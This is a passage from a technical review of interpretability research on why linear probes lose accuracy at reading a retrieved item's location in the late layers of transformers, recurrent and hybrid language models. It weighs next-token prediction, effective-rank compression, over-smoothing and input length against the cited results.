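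The same study also helps to rule out the final normalisation as a cause of the fall. Kazei's final-layer probe used the state after this normalisation, as in the revised version of Hoang and colleagues' paper. Retraining the probe on the state before normalisation gave an accuracy of 88.9% instead of 89.4%. Normalisation therefore had almost no effect on how accurately the probe could read this label, though the result might differ for a location label.

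Digit probes by Yu and colleagues and by Qiao and colleagues show a similar contrast between a digit needed immediately and one needed later, but only across different models and tasks.

### Labels that peak late or level off

Probe accuracy for some labels peaks in late layers even though those labels are not the next token. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, gave models a list of earlier outputs, each followed by a score, and asked for a new output with a higher score. They trained linear probes to predict each score from the hidden state of the score's own tokens, and measured probe accuracy by R², the share of the variation in scores that the probe explains. They also measured how strongly each earlier output's score correlated with the attention it received from newly generated tokens.

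| Model | Layers | Layer where attention best matches scores | Peak layer of the probe | R² at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 32 | 25 | 26 | 0.87 |
| Llama3-70B | 80 | 68 | 70 | 0.92 |
| Olmo3-7B | 32 | 22 | 24 | 0.85 |
| Olmo3-32B | 64 | 52 | 54 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 29 | 30 | 0.86 |

At these positions, the prompt has already given the score and continues with the next example, so the score isn't the next token. It still becomes most readable 75% to 88% of the way through the layers. But the peak comes just after the layer where attention tracks the scores most closely. When Kaneko and Baldwin set the score tokens' states to zero at one layer at a time, the scores also lost most of their influence on the output near that layer. This fits the idea that a label stays readable for as long as the model uses it. Later tokens can use an earlier token's label by attending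 to it.

If this rule holds, probe accuracy for location at the last prompt token should peak near the layer where the model replaces the pointer with the answer. It roughly does in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-32B, but that comparison combines two tasks and two sets of prompts.

Probes for remaining output length don't lose accuracy in the later layers. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained linear probes to predict how many more tokens a model would write. They compared layers in Qwen3-4B, using the states of the tokens in its answers to grade-school maths problems. The average error fell through the middle third of the network and then levelled off at about 80 tokens.

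This would contradict the prediction if remaining length had no effect on the next token, but it may well have one, since a model has to choose between another step and a conclusion. Merzouk and colleagues found some support for such an effect in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding the probe's direction to the states after layer 24 changed answer length to between 0.65 and 1.21 times normal, depending on the sign and size of the addition. They didn't compare this with adding a random direction, so the effect may not be specific to length.

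The example shows a weakness in the next-token argument. Once researchers have seen a curve, they can often find a reason why predicting the next token did or didn't require the label. They can test the argument only if they determine which layers use the label before looking at the curve. Enouen and Galhotra's transplants make this possible for location.

### From location to answer in one model

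In the document task of Lu and colleagues, location probes peak around layer 18, while the output head's score for the answer, which is the next token, rises from layer 20 to layer 31 of 32. The location therefore becomes harder to read as the answer's score rises, as we would expect if training to predict the next token explains the fall.

The method may exaggerate the rise up to layer 31. Lu and colleagues describe multiplying each hidden state by the output head and applying a softmax, but they don't mention the final normalisation. Without it, a longer vector gives larger scores even if its direction stays the same. Hidden states usually get longer with depth, so part of the rise could come from length alone.

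After layer 31, the answer's score falls too. It falls most steeply for gold documents at the end of the input, whose scores had risen most sharply in the middle layers. This seems odd, since the answer is the token the model is about to output, but the fall may be an effect of the measurement. Kazei points out that a widely used software library stores the final state after normalisation but all earlier states before normalisation. If Lu and colleagues used the stored states directly, their last two points are on different scales. The answer can also become more probable while its score falls, because a token's probability depends on its lead over other tokens.

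The curves also show that the answer's score at layer 31 rose higher when the gold document appeared later in the input. A location probe could use this difference even if the original pointer were gone, so some of the accuracy left at the final layer may come from how location affects the model's confidence in its answer.

### Changing the training objective

If training to predict the next token causes the fall, probe accuracy should peak at a different layer in models trained on a different objective. Embedding models are a natural comparison because they turn a text into a single vector and are trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Their final state has to represent the text rather than predict its next token.

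*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider et al., 2026) compared base and chat versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 to two embedding models. Each layer's vectors were tested on MTEB, a set of tasks such as text classification and document retrieval. In both the generative models and the embedding models, scores typically peaked in the last few layers, but not reliably at the final one. The embedding models' different training objective therefore didn't consistently move the peak to the final layer.

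The training objective did seem to affect the shape of the curve. On several kinds of task, the ordinary models improved in the early layers, got worse in the middle and then recovered. The embedding models stayed level or improved slowly in the middle, then improved sharply. However, Rizwan and colleagues used the last token's state for the embedding models and an average over all tokens for the ordinary ones. One of the embedding models, built on Gemma 3, also uses full attention in every layer, unlike Gemma 3 itself. These differences could have changed the curves too. The tasks also concern a text's meaning rather than the location of one item.

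The base and chat versions are more closely matched. Rizwan and colleagues tested whether a sentence's vector was closer to a paraphrase than to a sentence with similar words but a different meaning. The two versions performed almost equally up to about the middle of the network, after which the chat version improved faster. As measured by this test, further training changed the later layers most. But both versions still generate one token at a time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of next-token prediction.

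Rizwan and colleagues also trained probes to identify the token at each position from its own hidden state. Accuracy was highest in the earliest layers and lowest around the middle, then partly recovered before falling again near the end. The last fall fits the next-token argument, because a token usually differs from the one after it. But the recovery doesn't fit the idea that accuracy simply declines once the model has last used the information, and it shows that a label can become harder to read in the middle layers for reasons unrelated to the output head.

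A researcher could run a cleaner test by keeping the model, documents and gold positions the same but asking for the number of the document that contains the answer, instead of the answer itself. On prompts where the model gets the number right, the location is the next token, or at least determines it. If the next-token argument is right, a location probe should stay accurate up to the final layer when the model has to give the document number, and lose accuracy when it has to give the answer. An equal fall in both conditions would be strong evidence against the argument.

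### Why some models keep the location

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-32B are the clearest problem for this argument. In the revised version of Hoang and colleagues' paper, the key-value location probes for both models stay almost perfectly accurate up to the final layer. The training objective allows a model to lose the location but doesn't require it.

The gradient may explain this. If the correct token already has a probability of 0.99, its term in the sum has a weight of only −0.01, and the weights of all the other tokens add up to 0.01. A location signal that barely lowers that probability adds almost nothing to the loss, so training does little to remove it. The location also takes up few of the state's directions, which leaves plenty of room for the answer.

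In agents, too, hidden states can hold information that has little effect on the output. In *PR-OPD*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a model reread its own responses with and without short written advice in the context. The advice changed the hidden states at more than 80% of response tokens, but changed the probability of the chosen token at fewer than a quarter. Linear probes on the hidden states could distinguish the advice written for a response from advice written for a different one, while probes on features of the output did no better than chance. These figures don't single out the final layer, so they support the general point more than any claim about where the information ends up.

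The models share this training objective, so it also can't explain why probe accuracy falls far more on documents than on key-value retrieval in Llama-3.1-8B, or why it falls so much on both in GPT-Neo-1.3B. Some other factor must determine how much information about the location remains, such as the strength of the signal at its peak or what the later layers add.

The size of the fall may also depend on how many layers remain after the switch from pointer to answer. Half of the network remains in Llama-3.1-8B, but only a fifth in Qwen2.5-32B, whose document accuracy falls much less. This is an inference from two models that also differ in size and training. It also doesn't explain Llama's key-value result, where probe accuracy for the location barely falls over the remaining half of the network.

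## Does compression of the hidden states explain the fall?

Probe accuracy may instead fall because late layers compress the hidden states. If the states occupy fewer directions near the end of the network, they could lose details, including the gold item's location, whatever token the model has to output next. Compression could also explain why the fall varies so much between models, which the next-token account can't explain alone. If so, the models that compress their states most should lose the most probe accuracy.

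### Effective rank

Testing this requires a measure of how many directions a set of states occupies. Take the states of all n tokens of a prompt after one layer and stack them into a matrix with n rows and d columns. The matrix has singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how far the states extend along a series of perpendicular directions. The ordinary rank counts every singular value above zero, so a direction that the states barely use counts as much as one they use heavily. Effective rank gives each direction a weight instead:

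p_k = σ_k / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …), and effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k).

Suppose the singular values are 4, 3, 2 and 1. The weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the terms of the sum are 0.367, 0.361, 0.322 and 0.230. They add up to 1.280, and exp(1.280) is about 3.6. Four equal singular values would give exactly 4, and a single nonzero one would give 1.

Some studies square the singular values before computing the weights and call the resulting sum matrix-based entropy. In the same example, the weights become 0.533, 0.300, 0.133 and 0.033, and the exponential of the entropy is 2.9. Squaring gives the largest directions more influence, so the two measures can move in opposite directions. In an example from the revised version of Hoang and colleagues' paper, the singular values change from 10, 2 and eight values of 0.1 to 12, 2 and eight values of 0.2. The effective rank rises from 2.19 to 2.49,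 while the squared version falls from 1.19 to 1.15.

### Better results from the middle layers

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) connected compression to the usefulness of middle layers. They tested Pythia, Llama 3, the state-space model Mamba, BERT, which reads text in both directions, and LLM2Vec, versions of Llama 3 adapted to do the same. They used each layer's states as text embeddings in 32 English tasks from MTEB, covering classification, sentence similarity, clustering, reranking and classifying pairs of texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one. The average gain was 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the middle.

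They then computed matrix-based entropy in two ways. Prompt entropy measures how widely the tokens within one prompt spread out. Dataset entropy averages each prompt into one vector and measures how widely those vectors spread out. They also measured how sharply the states turn from one token to the next and how much adding typing errors to the text changes them.

Skean and colleagues explain that middle layers do better because they balance keeping information against discarding noise, and suggest that the final layer can become too specialised for the training objective. But the compression they measured occurs at the wrong depth to explain a late fall in accuracy. In Pythia-410M, prompt entropy dips in the middle of the network, where the embeddings work best. Entropy varies less across layers in Mamba and stays high throughout BERT.

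The correlations support the same conclusion, since most of the measures, including entropy, correlated strongly but inversely with task performance across Pythia-410M's layers. Its more compressed layers therefore tended to do better. Entropy is a poor guide to quality in any case. Both LLM2Vec versions of Llama 3 that Skean and colleagues examined were less sensitive to typing errors than the original, but one had higher prompt entropy and the other had lower.

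Skean and colleagues attribute the dip to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each piece of its input from the earlier ones. They compared five image models. The four trained without this method became steadily more accurate up to the final layer. The fifth, AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image, had both an entropy dip and its best accuracy in the middle layers. This supports a role for the training objective, although the models also differ in other ways.

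### One very long vector

Much of the dip in entropy comes from a single token. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) studied transformers with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. In the early layers, the first token's vector typically becomes a thousand to ten thousand times longer, and entropy collapses at the same layers.

They prove that such a vector forces the collapse. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest squared singular value is at least M, so its share of the total is at least M / (M + R). Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens whose vectors are perpendicular, the first with length 1,000 and the rest with length 1. The share is at least 1,000,000 / 1,000,999, or 99.9%. The exponential of the matrix-based entropy is 1.01, almost what it would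 be if all the vectors lay along a single direction, although the other 999 still point in 999 different directions. The effective rank, which doesn't square the singular values, is 63.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed the cause with an intervention in Llama-3-8B. When they removed what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token, that token's vector stayed about as long as the others, and entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02.

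The collapse lasts from about 20% to 85% of depth. After that, the other tokens' vectors catch up in length and entropy recovers. Linear probes trained on multiple-choice questions and sentence sentiment peaked between 25% and 75% of depth and then declined. Their accuracy was therefore highest while the states were most compressed and fell as the compression lifted, which is the opposite of what we would expect if compression in the late layers caused the fall.

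Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that compression helps the probes by concentrating useful features in a few directions. Their theorem makes this less convincing, because one long vector at the start of the prompt can produce all of the measured compression without changing any other token's vector. A researcher could test the idea by removing the long vector and retraining the probes.

### Over-smoothing in state-space models

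Hidden states can also become too similar without any outlier. In over-smoothing, the hidden states of different tokens grow more alike with each layer until they are hard to tell apart. State-space models seem prone to this because their running state acts somewhat like a moving average of past tokens.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, prove a limit on how different the running states at two tokens can be. If a is the smallest decay factor in a layer and T is the number of tokens, the largest difference between running states is at most

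1 − a^(T−1)

times the largest difference between the inputs that the layer writes into them. The proof assumes that each decay factor and the matching weight on new input add up to at most 1, and that the inputs take values on both sides of zero.

With 1,000 tokens and a = 0.999, the limit is 0.63, so the layer must remove at least 37% of the largest difference. With a = 0.99, the limit is 0.99996, so the guaranteed reduction is only 0.004%. The theorem also applies only to the running state inside a layer, whereas a probe reads the residual stream, which still contains the outputs of earlier layers.

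Wang and colleagues divided the average squared distance between token states by the states' average squared length, scaling the result so that identical states score 0 and perpendicular states of equal length score 1. In a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba model, this score tended to fall rapidly in the deeper layers. It fell more slowly in a Pythia transformer of the same size.

They also trained Mamba models of different depths. With 2,048-token inputs, models with more than 48 layers had a higher loss than 16-layer models. Over-smoothing could explain this, but very deep models can also be harder to train for other reasons.

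A change to the architecture gives more direct evidence that smoothing hurts retrieval. Wang and colleagues trained small Mamba models to recall values from lists of 64 to 256 key-value pairs. In some models, they fixed one decay factor at 0, so one channel of the running state held only the current token instead of blending it with earlier ones. This raised average recall from 71.6% to 81.4% in a four-layer model. It made no difference with two layers (72.1% both times), as expected if smoothing builds up with depth. Fixing another factor at 1, so one channel's state never decays, raised the four-layer model's recall further to 93.4%.

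These figures show that less smoothing can help a recurrent model retrieve. They don't establish that smoothing makes a location probe less accurate in the last layers, because they measure the models' answers and the change affects training as well as the similarity of the final states.

Hybrid models give a reason to doubt that compression explains the fall. In the revised version of their paper, Hoang and colleagues applied Wang and colleagues' measure to five sets of ordinary text, such as news articles and chat conversations. At the output, the measure averaged 81% to 91% of its peak value in transformers, 61% to 75% in recurrent models, and 46% to 52% in hybrids. Yet hybrids have the most accurate final-layer probes on key-value retrieval. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, the measure fell to just over 1% of its peak on these texts, but the model's final-layer probe still found the right key-value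 pair 99.6% of the time.

### Comparing rank with probe accuracy

Hoang and colleagues tested the compression account on the same 21 models whose location probes they trained. For the revised version, they computed effective rank at every layer on 2,000-token inputs from seven datasets, including the two retrieval tasks. They divided each rank by its largest possible value, the smaller of n and d, and calculated how much of the peak remained at the output.

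The average peak was similar for all three kinds of model, at 0.476 for transformers, 0.493 for recurrent models and 0.495 for hybrids. At the output, transformers kept 87.3% of their peak on average, recurrent models 55.2% and hybrids 56.1%. On key-value retrieval, probes lose almost the same number of accuracy points on recurrent models as on transformers. If compression determined the size of the loss, recurrent models should lose far more.

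The seven-dataset averages hide large differences between tasks, so the table lists each retrieval task separately. "Rank kept" is the percentage of peak effective rank that remains at the output, and the drops are in percentage points. The average drops exclude Qwen2.5-32B.

| Kind | Key-value: rank kept | Key-value: accuracy drop | Documents: rank kept | Documents: accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
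| Transformers | 61.8 | 15.8 | 94.2 | 27.3 |
| Recurrent models | 24.1 | 15.5 | 67.0 | 14.2 |
| Hybrids | 33.6 | 6.2 | 66.1 | 19.7 |

Transformers and hybrids both compress their states far less on documents than on key-value retrieval, but lose many more points of accuracy on documents. On key-value retrieval, recurrent models lose a larger share of their margin over chance than transformers do (28% against 19%), which is consistent with compression causing the fall. But hybrids lose only 7%, although they keep barely half as much rank as transformers.

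Individual models contradict the prediction even more clearly. GPT-Neo-1.3B keeps 96.5% of its peak rank across the seven datasets, more than any other model, but has the largest accuracy drop on documents. Qwen2.5-32B keeps 63.2%, less than any other transformer, but has the smallest drop on documents of all 21 models. Falcon-H1-1.5B keeps 15.2%, the least of any model, but loses only 0.4 points on key-value retrieval.

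Across the 21 models, the orderings by average rank kept and by accuracy lost have a correlation of about −0.1 on key-value retrieval and +0.4 on documents. If compression caused the fall, both correlations should be clearly negative. There are few models and many are related, so the positive correlation isn't good evidence that compression protects accuracy, but it doesn't support the idea that compression reduces it.

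The most closely matched models, Mamba2-2.7B and Mamba2Attn-2.7B, also fit the compression account poorly. On key-value retrieval, they keep similar shares of their peak rank (10.0% for Mamba2 and 11.7% for Mamba2Attn), but their final-layer probes are 55.1% and 90.8% accurate. Mamba2's accuracy falls 24.7 points from its peak, while Mamba2Attn's falls 9.2 points from a higher peak. On documents, Mamba2Attn keeps a smaller share of its peak rank than Mamba2 (42.8% against 50.2%), but its final probe is again more accurate.

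### Correlations within a model

The best evidence for the compression account comes from comparing layers within each model. Hoang and colleagues calculated the correlation across layers between effective rank and probe accuracy. In the revised version of their paper, the correlation is positive in 15 of the 21 models on key-value retrieval and in 18 on documents. On key-value retrieval, it is positive in all six transformers, ranging from +0.31 in Llama-3.1-8B to +0.85 in Pythia-2.8B. Layers with more varied token states therefore usually have more accurate probes.

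However, two curves that both rise early and fall late will correlate even if neither affects the other. These correlations also include the first layers, where the probe fails because attention hasn't yet moved the location to the last token. A fairer test of the fall would use only the layers after the peak and check whether sudden losses of rank and accuracy occur at the same layers.

The correlation can also change sign with the task. In Mamba2-2.7B, it is −0.34 on key-value retrieval and +0.95 on documents. Hoang and colleagues measured rank and probe accuracy on separate inputs, so they can't show whether the prompts with the most compressed states are the ones where the probe fails.

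In the hybrid Zamba2-1.2B, accuracy can rise while the states become more concentrated. On key-value retrieval, probe accuracy up to the peak rises by an average of 15.3 points at stages with attention and 2.9 points at the others. The squared version of effective rank falls more at the attention stages, but Hoang and colleagues found no larger fall there in the ordinary version. Attention may write the retrieved information into a few strong directions, which would lower the squared measure without removing the location information.

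### Why the two measures can differ

A location probe uses the last token's state from many prompts, while effective rank is calculated from a matrix of all the token states in one prompt. The last token's state is one of 2,000 rows in that matrix, so it could lose all information about the location with almost no change in effective rank.

A probe can also be perfectly accurate when effective rank is low. Suppose every token of a prompt had the same state, which pointed in one direction when the gold item was in slot 1 and in a different direction when it was in slot 2. The effective rank of each prompt would be 1, the lowest possible value, yet a probe could tell the slots apart perfectly.

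A probe also needs very few directions. Hoang and colleagues prove that it needs at most K − 1 for K positions, which is ten on the key-value task and six on the document task. Even Falcon-H1-1.5B, which has the lowest final rank of all the models, has an average effective rank of about 150 at the output. That figure describes tokens rather than prompts, but it roughly indicates how many directions remain after heavy compression.

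High rank doesn't guarantee readable information either. When Hoang and colleagues replaced most of the recurrent models' learned weights with random ones, average output rank rose from 0.274 to between 0.654 and 0.705, depending on the method. Random weights keep the tokens varied but don't retrieve anything. The increase also shows that compression depends on the trained weights and isn't an unavoidable effect of recurrence.

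### How recurrent updates can erase differences

Hoang and colleagues show mathematically how repeated recurrent updates could compress the states. Their construction has two tokens with the vectors

(c, ξ₁) and (c, ξ₂),

where c is a part that both tokens share and ξ is a part specific to each. They choose the weights of a Mamba2 block so that its update leaves c alone and moves both ξ values slightly towards zero. If the model applies the same block again and again, the token-specific parts shrink away and the effective rank approaches 1. Each step can be very small, so the states can change smoothly from layer to layer and still lose nearly all their variety.

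In a simplified version, c is 1, the ξ values start at 1 and −1, and each layer shrinks them by 5%. After 64 layers, the ξ values are 0.0375 and −0.0375, and the effective rank has fallen from 2 to 1.17.

The construction proves that such weights exist, but not that training produces them. The proof covers only small initial differences and small updates. It also reuses one block, whereas each layer of a trained model has its own weights.

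Whether this kind of compression lowers the probe's accuracy depends on where the model stores the location. The updates erase a location stored in the last token's ξ, but one stored in a part that all the tokens share can survive even when the tokens become identical. If attention has written the location only to the last token, any layer that makes that token more like its neighbours could erase it.

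A second result gives conditions under which an attention update survives later recurrent layers. The update's effect is the difference between the model's states with and without it, on the same input. If each later recurrent block's own contribution changes by at most s times as much as the block's input, with s below 1, then after k blocks this difference is between (1 − s)^k and (1 + s)^k times its size right after the attention layer.

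In Mamba2Attn-2.7B, seven recurrent blocks follow the last attention layer. If s were 0.1 in all of them, between 48% and 195% of the difference would remain. If s were 0.5, less than 1% could remain. The result rules out a large loss only if s is small, and a researcher would have to measure s in the trained model.

Survival in this sense depends only on the size of the difference. Hoang and colleagues state that, for a probe to read the location at the output, a linear classifier must also be able to separate the surviving updates by slot after the final normalisation. Mamba2Attn's final probes are accurate, which suggests that the model meets this condition for most key-value prompts, even though its token states as a whole have lost nearly 90% of their peak rank.

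### What compression leaves unexplained

Compression of a prompt's token states can't be the general cause of the fall. It doesn't predict which models lose the most accuracy, or on which task, and in many transformers the states are most compressed in the middle layers, where probes do best. Compression may still contribute in recurrent models such as Mamba2, which lose both rank and accuracy in the late layers. But in Mamba2Attn, the location stays largely readable despite a similar loss of rank.

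A narrower kind of compression could still explain the fall, if the last token's states for different gold positions move closer together. The shrinking distances that Lu and colleagues saw in Llama-3-8B fit this description. Effective rank can't detect this because it is measured within a single prompt. Skean and colleagues' dataset entropy is a better measure because it compares prompts, but it averages over all tokens, which dilutes the last one, and most of the variation between prompts is unrelated to the gold position.

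A better measure would use only the last token's states. It would average the states for each gold position, then divide the distances between these averages by the spread of individual prompts around them. If this ratio fell at the layers where probe accuracy falls, and in proportion to the accuracy drop across models, loss of separation between positions would explain the fall.

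## How does a longer input change the curve?

Probe accuracy may fall because the last token's states for different gold positions move closer together. If so, longer inputs should make the fall worse, because the same vector has to distinguish more positions. Hoang and colleagues tested the effect of length in the first version of their paper, from October 2025, by training location probes at every layer on inputs of about 300, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens. The revised version uses only one prompt size per task.

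### Accuracy at four lengths

The table gives first-version averages over key-value retrieval and multi-document question answering. The peak is the final accuracy plus the drop, and the last column is the drop divided by the peak.

| Model | Input (tokens) | Peak | Final | Drop | Share of peak lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 300 | 99.6 | 88.7 | 10.9 | 11% |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 1,000 | 89.4 | 70.7 | 18.7 | 21% |
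| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 2,000 | 78.4 | 53.1 | 25.3 | 32% |
| Mamba-2.8B | 300 | 99.4 | 93.0 | 6.4 | 6% |
| Mamba-2.8B | 1,000 | 74.2 | 62.5 | 11.7 | 16% |
| Mamba-2.8B | 2,000 | 55.7 | 41.7 | 14.0 | 25% |
| Mamba-2.8B | 4,000 | 48.9 | 36.7 | 12.2 | 25% |

At 300 tokens, both models have a layer from which a probe can read the location almost perfectly. As the input grows, peak accuracy falls, and accuracy at the final layer falls more. Between 300 and 2,000 tokens, GPT-Neo-2.7B drops 21.2 points at the peak and 35.6 at the final layer.

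In Mamba-2.8B, the gap between peak and final-layer accuracy stops widening and narrows from 14.0 points at 2,000 tokens to 12.2 at 4,000. Accuracy falls at both layers, but it falls more at the peak. At 4,000 tokens, final-layer accuracy is still a quarter lower than peak accuracy.

The 4,000-token result is also harder to interpret. GPT-Neo and Pythia can't take inputs that long, so they can't be compared with Mamba at that length. Mamba has no such limit, but its training texts were only about 2,000 tokens long, so at 4,000 it has to carry information further than it did in training. Any change in its curve at 4,000 tokens could therefore come from the longer input itself or from Mamba's lack of training at that length.

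The smooth decline in the table is an average across tasks and doesn't hold for all of them. In the separate key-value results, accuracy doesn't always fall as the input gets longer.

### More items mean more classes

In the first version's key-value task, each pair was a separate class, so a longer list gave the probe more classes to choose from. The revised version's 35 pairs take up roughly 2,000 tokens. At that density, lengthening the input from 300 to 4,000 tokens raises the number of pairs from about five to about 70. With one class per pair, chance accuracy falls from 20% to 1.4%.

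Adjusting for chance doesn't remove the trend. Suppose chance accuracy, averaged over both tasks, was 35% at 300 tokens (five pairs or two documents) and 5% at 2,000 tokens (35 pairs or 13 documents). GPT-Neo-2.7B would then lose 17% of its margin over chance at the shorter length and 34% at the longer one. Mamba-2.8B would lose 10% and 28%.

But this adjustment only corrects for lucky guesses. Extra classes also make the task harder for a probe that isn't guessing, because the correct position has to outscore more incorrect ones. Suppose the probe's scores for all positions vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the correct position's average score is 3 higher than the others' at the peak layer and 2 higher at the final layer. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

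| Classes | Peak (lead of 3) | Final (lead of 2) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94.5 | 78.8 | 15.7 |
| 35 | 79.3 | 46.9 | 32.4 |
| 70 | 71.9 | 36.9 | 35.0 |

The signal weakens by the same amount in every row, yet the drop in accuracy doubles between 5 and 35 classes and then grows only slightly. The measured drops also widen at first and then level off, so the number of classes alone could produce much of the pattern in the sweep, even if the late layers processed long and short inputs identically.

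A researcher could check this without running the models again, because the probe's stored scores include one for every position in each prompt. Comparing the correct position's score with those of four randomly chosen others gives a five-way accuracy at any length. If the drop in that accuracy still grows from 300 to 2,000 tokens, the late layers lose more of the signal on longer inputs. Alternatively, the researcher could lengthen the list but keep the number of positions where the gold item can appear the same.

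Accuracy can also understate how well a probe locates items in a long list, because it treats near misses and large errors alike. For an item in slot 40, a guess of slot 41 is scored the same as a guess of slot 3. If the hidden state encodes position as a point along a path of fixed length, neighbouring slots in a list of 70 are half as far apart as in a list of 35. The probe would then make more near misses even though it locates the item just as precisely relative to the whole input. Reporting the average distance between the predicted and correct slots would reveal this.

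### More of a long list is in the middle

Even at a fixed length, accuracy depends strongly on where the gold item is, in transformers as well as recurrent models. In the revised version of Hoang and colleagues' paper, transformers' average peak-layer accuracy is over 90% when the gold document is last but 51.7% when it is in the middle. For hybrids, the figures are 87.5% and 43.2%. Only hybrids on key-value retrieval are nearly unaffected, averaging at least 97.3% at every position.

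A longer list has more items in the middle only, and this alone can lower the average accuracy. Suppose that a probe is right 95% of the time for the first two and last three items of any list, and 40% of the time for the rest. Its overall accuracy would be 95% with 5 items, 56% with 17, 48% with 35 and 44% with 70. Mamba-2.8B's peak accuracy falls in a similar way, steeply at first and much less between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens.

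In this example, no item becomes harder to find when the list grows. Separate curves for each position would show whether the real models behave this way. If accuracy for the third-last item stays the same from 300 to 4,000 tokens, the average falls because the mix of positions changes. If accuracy for that item also falls, the extra length itself makes items harder to find.

### Later peaks and wrong answers

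Length and position may also affect the layer where accuracy peaks. Lu and colleagues ran additional document tasks with 35, 40, 45 and 50 documents. For each gold position, they compared the layer where the location probe was most accurate with how often the model answered correctly. The model answered correctly less often for positions with a later peak (p < 0.00005 for a test of zero slope). They infer that a model is more likely to answer correctly if it locates the document in an earlier layer.

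The correlation is compatible with that reading, but it would also appear if the peak layer had no effect on the answer, because a document's position influences both the peak layer and the model's accuracy. Suppose probe accuracy peaks at layer 14 for documents near the edges, and the model answers 80% of questions about them correctly, while for documents in the middle the peak is at layer 20 and the model answers 55% correctly. A line through all the points would slope down even if the peak layer made no difference within either group. The number of documents could have the same effect, since a longer list could both delay the peak and lead to more wrong answers for separate reasons.

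Part of the delay in the middle may come from the probe rather than the model, because a probe has fewer ways to be wrong at the edges of a list. The comparison also covers only positions where the best probe was more than 60% accurate. Lu and colleagues set this threshold to limit the influence of outliers, but it excludes the positions that are hardest for a probe to identify, and the slope among those could be different.

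The very small p-value doesn't resolve this. It measures how surprising the slope would be if there were no relationship, and position alone is enough to create one. The calculation also treats the points as independent, which makes the p-value too small if neighbouring positions in the same model have similar peak layers and generation accuracy, as is likely.

A comparison within one position would be more informative. For example, a researcher could keep the target document 20th of 40 and check whether a probe from a fairly early layer finds it more often on prompts the model answers correctly. This would hold position and length constant, but some questions would still be harder than others, so the comparison couldn't prove that early localisation causes correct answers.

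### More competition for attention

The simplest reason to expect a weaker signal in longer inputs is that the softmax in attention divides a fixed total weight of 1 among all the items. If the gold item's attention score exceeds that of every other item by 5, it gets 97% of the weight in a list of five pairs, 81% with 35 and 68% with 70. With 1,750 pairs, or about 100,000 tokens at the same density, it gets 8%. The remaining 92% goes to the other items, which makes the gold item's position harder to read from the weighted sum.

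A model can compensate by matching the question more sharply. To keep 80% of the weight on the gold item, the lead has to be 4.9 with 35 pairs, 5.6 with 70 and 8.9 with 1,750. Each doubling of the list requires only about 0.7 more, so retrieval can still work on a long input. In an appendix to the first version of their paper, Hoang and colleagues approximate the attention weights as 1/n for n tokens. This is reasonable for a head that doesn't favor particular tokens, but a head that retrieves has to weight tokens unevenly.

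Picking out the gold item from a longer input may take more layers, which would also explain why peaks come later. If one layer gives the gold item 30% of the attention weight, the last token's state then contains some information about it, which the next attention layer can use to form a better query. With more competitors, the gold item gets less weight at first, so the model may need another layer to find it. Results from two closely related models fit this idea. Location accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B peaks at 100% at layer 10 with 35 pairs, while accuracy in Llama-3-8B reaches 100% at layer 13 with 100 pairs. This is weak evidence, because the studies trained their probes differently and the peak layer means little when several layers are close to 100%.

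The kind of distractor can matter more than the number of distractors. A distractor whose attention score is 1 below the gold item's gets as much weight as 55 distractors whose scores are 5 below the gold item's. A few passages on the same subject could therefore interfere more than thousands of tokens of unrelated text, which may be one reason documents are harder than random keys.

None of this explains why the effect is largest in the middle, since the softmax treats all positions alike. The scores must already be higher near the edges. One possible cause, which Lu and colleagues mention, is that training texts often put important information near particular points, so models may learn to look there. Another is that a model's own position codes are less distinct in the middle of a list, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues found.

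### Position encoding in models trained on longer texts

Enouen and Galhotra's list probes showed that how distinct those codes are depends partly on the model's position encoding. The models were trained first on texts of 16,000 tokens and then on texts of 32,000. One design has full attention and rotary encoding in every layer, and another has rotary encoding only in its short-range layers. A third also has short-range layers but uses rotary encoding in every layer, so comparing it with the other two separates the effect of the short attention range from that of the encoding.

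The table shows how accurately the probe predicted a statement's position in the list and how often the models retrieved the right values. In the two "one key" tests, the text contained four keys of four words each, and the model had to return the value of one key. The keys shared either no words or two words.

| Rotary encoding | Training length | Place in list | One key, none shared | One key, two shared | All values of a key |
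|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer, full attention | 16,000 | 94.8 | 97.0 | 84.6 | 35.0 |
| Every layer, half short-range | 16,000 | 91.6 | 92.6 | 75.4 | 44.0 |
| Short-range layers only | 16,000 | 82.7 | 88.2 | 57.4 | 80.8 |
| Every layer, full attention | 32,000 | 94.9 | 96.8 | 82.6 | 25.2 |
| Every layer, half short-range | 32,000 | 92.7 | 82.6 | 57.4 | 26.4 |
| Short-range layers only | 32,000 | 83.9 | 76.0 | 46.8 | 53.8 |

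Training on longer texts changed the probe's accuracy by at most 1.2 points, while the choice of encoding changed it by 11 or 12 points. But all the lists had 20 statements, so the figures describe models built for long texts and don't measure how readable position is across 32,000 tokens. They also come from one layer and from the statements' own tokens, so a curve for the last prompt token could look different.

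In the retrieval tests, the design with the least readable positions was the worst at picking one key out of four, especially when the keys were similar, but by far the best at returning every value of a key. Enouen and Galhotra explain this by a shift from finding an item by its place to finding it by its content, which they confirmed by transplanting hidden states between prompts. A location probe may therefore do badly on such a model even when the model retrieves well.

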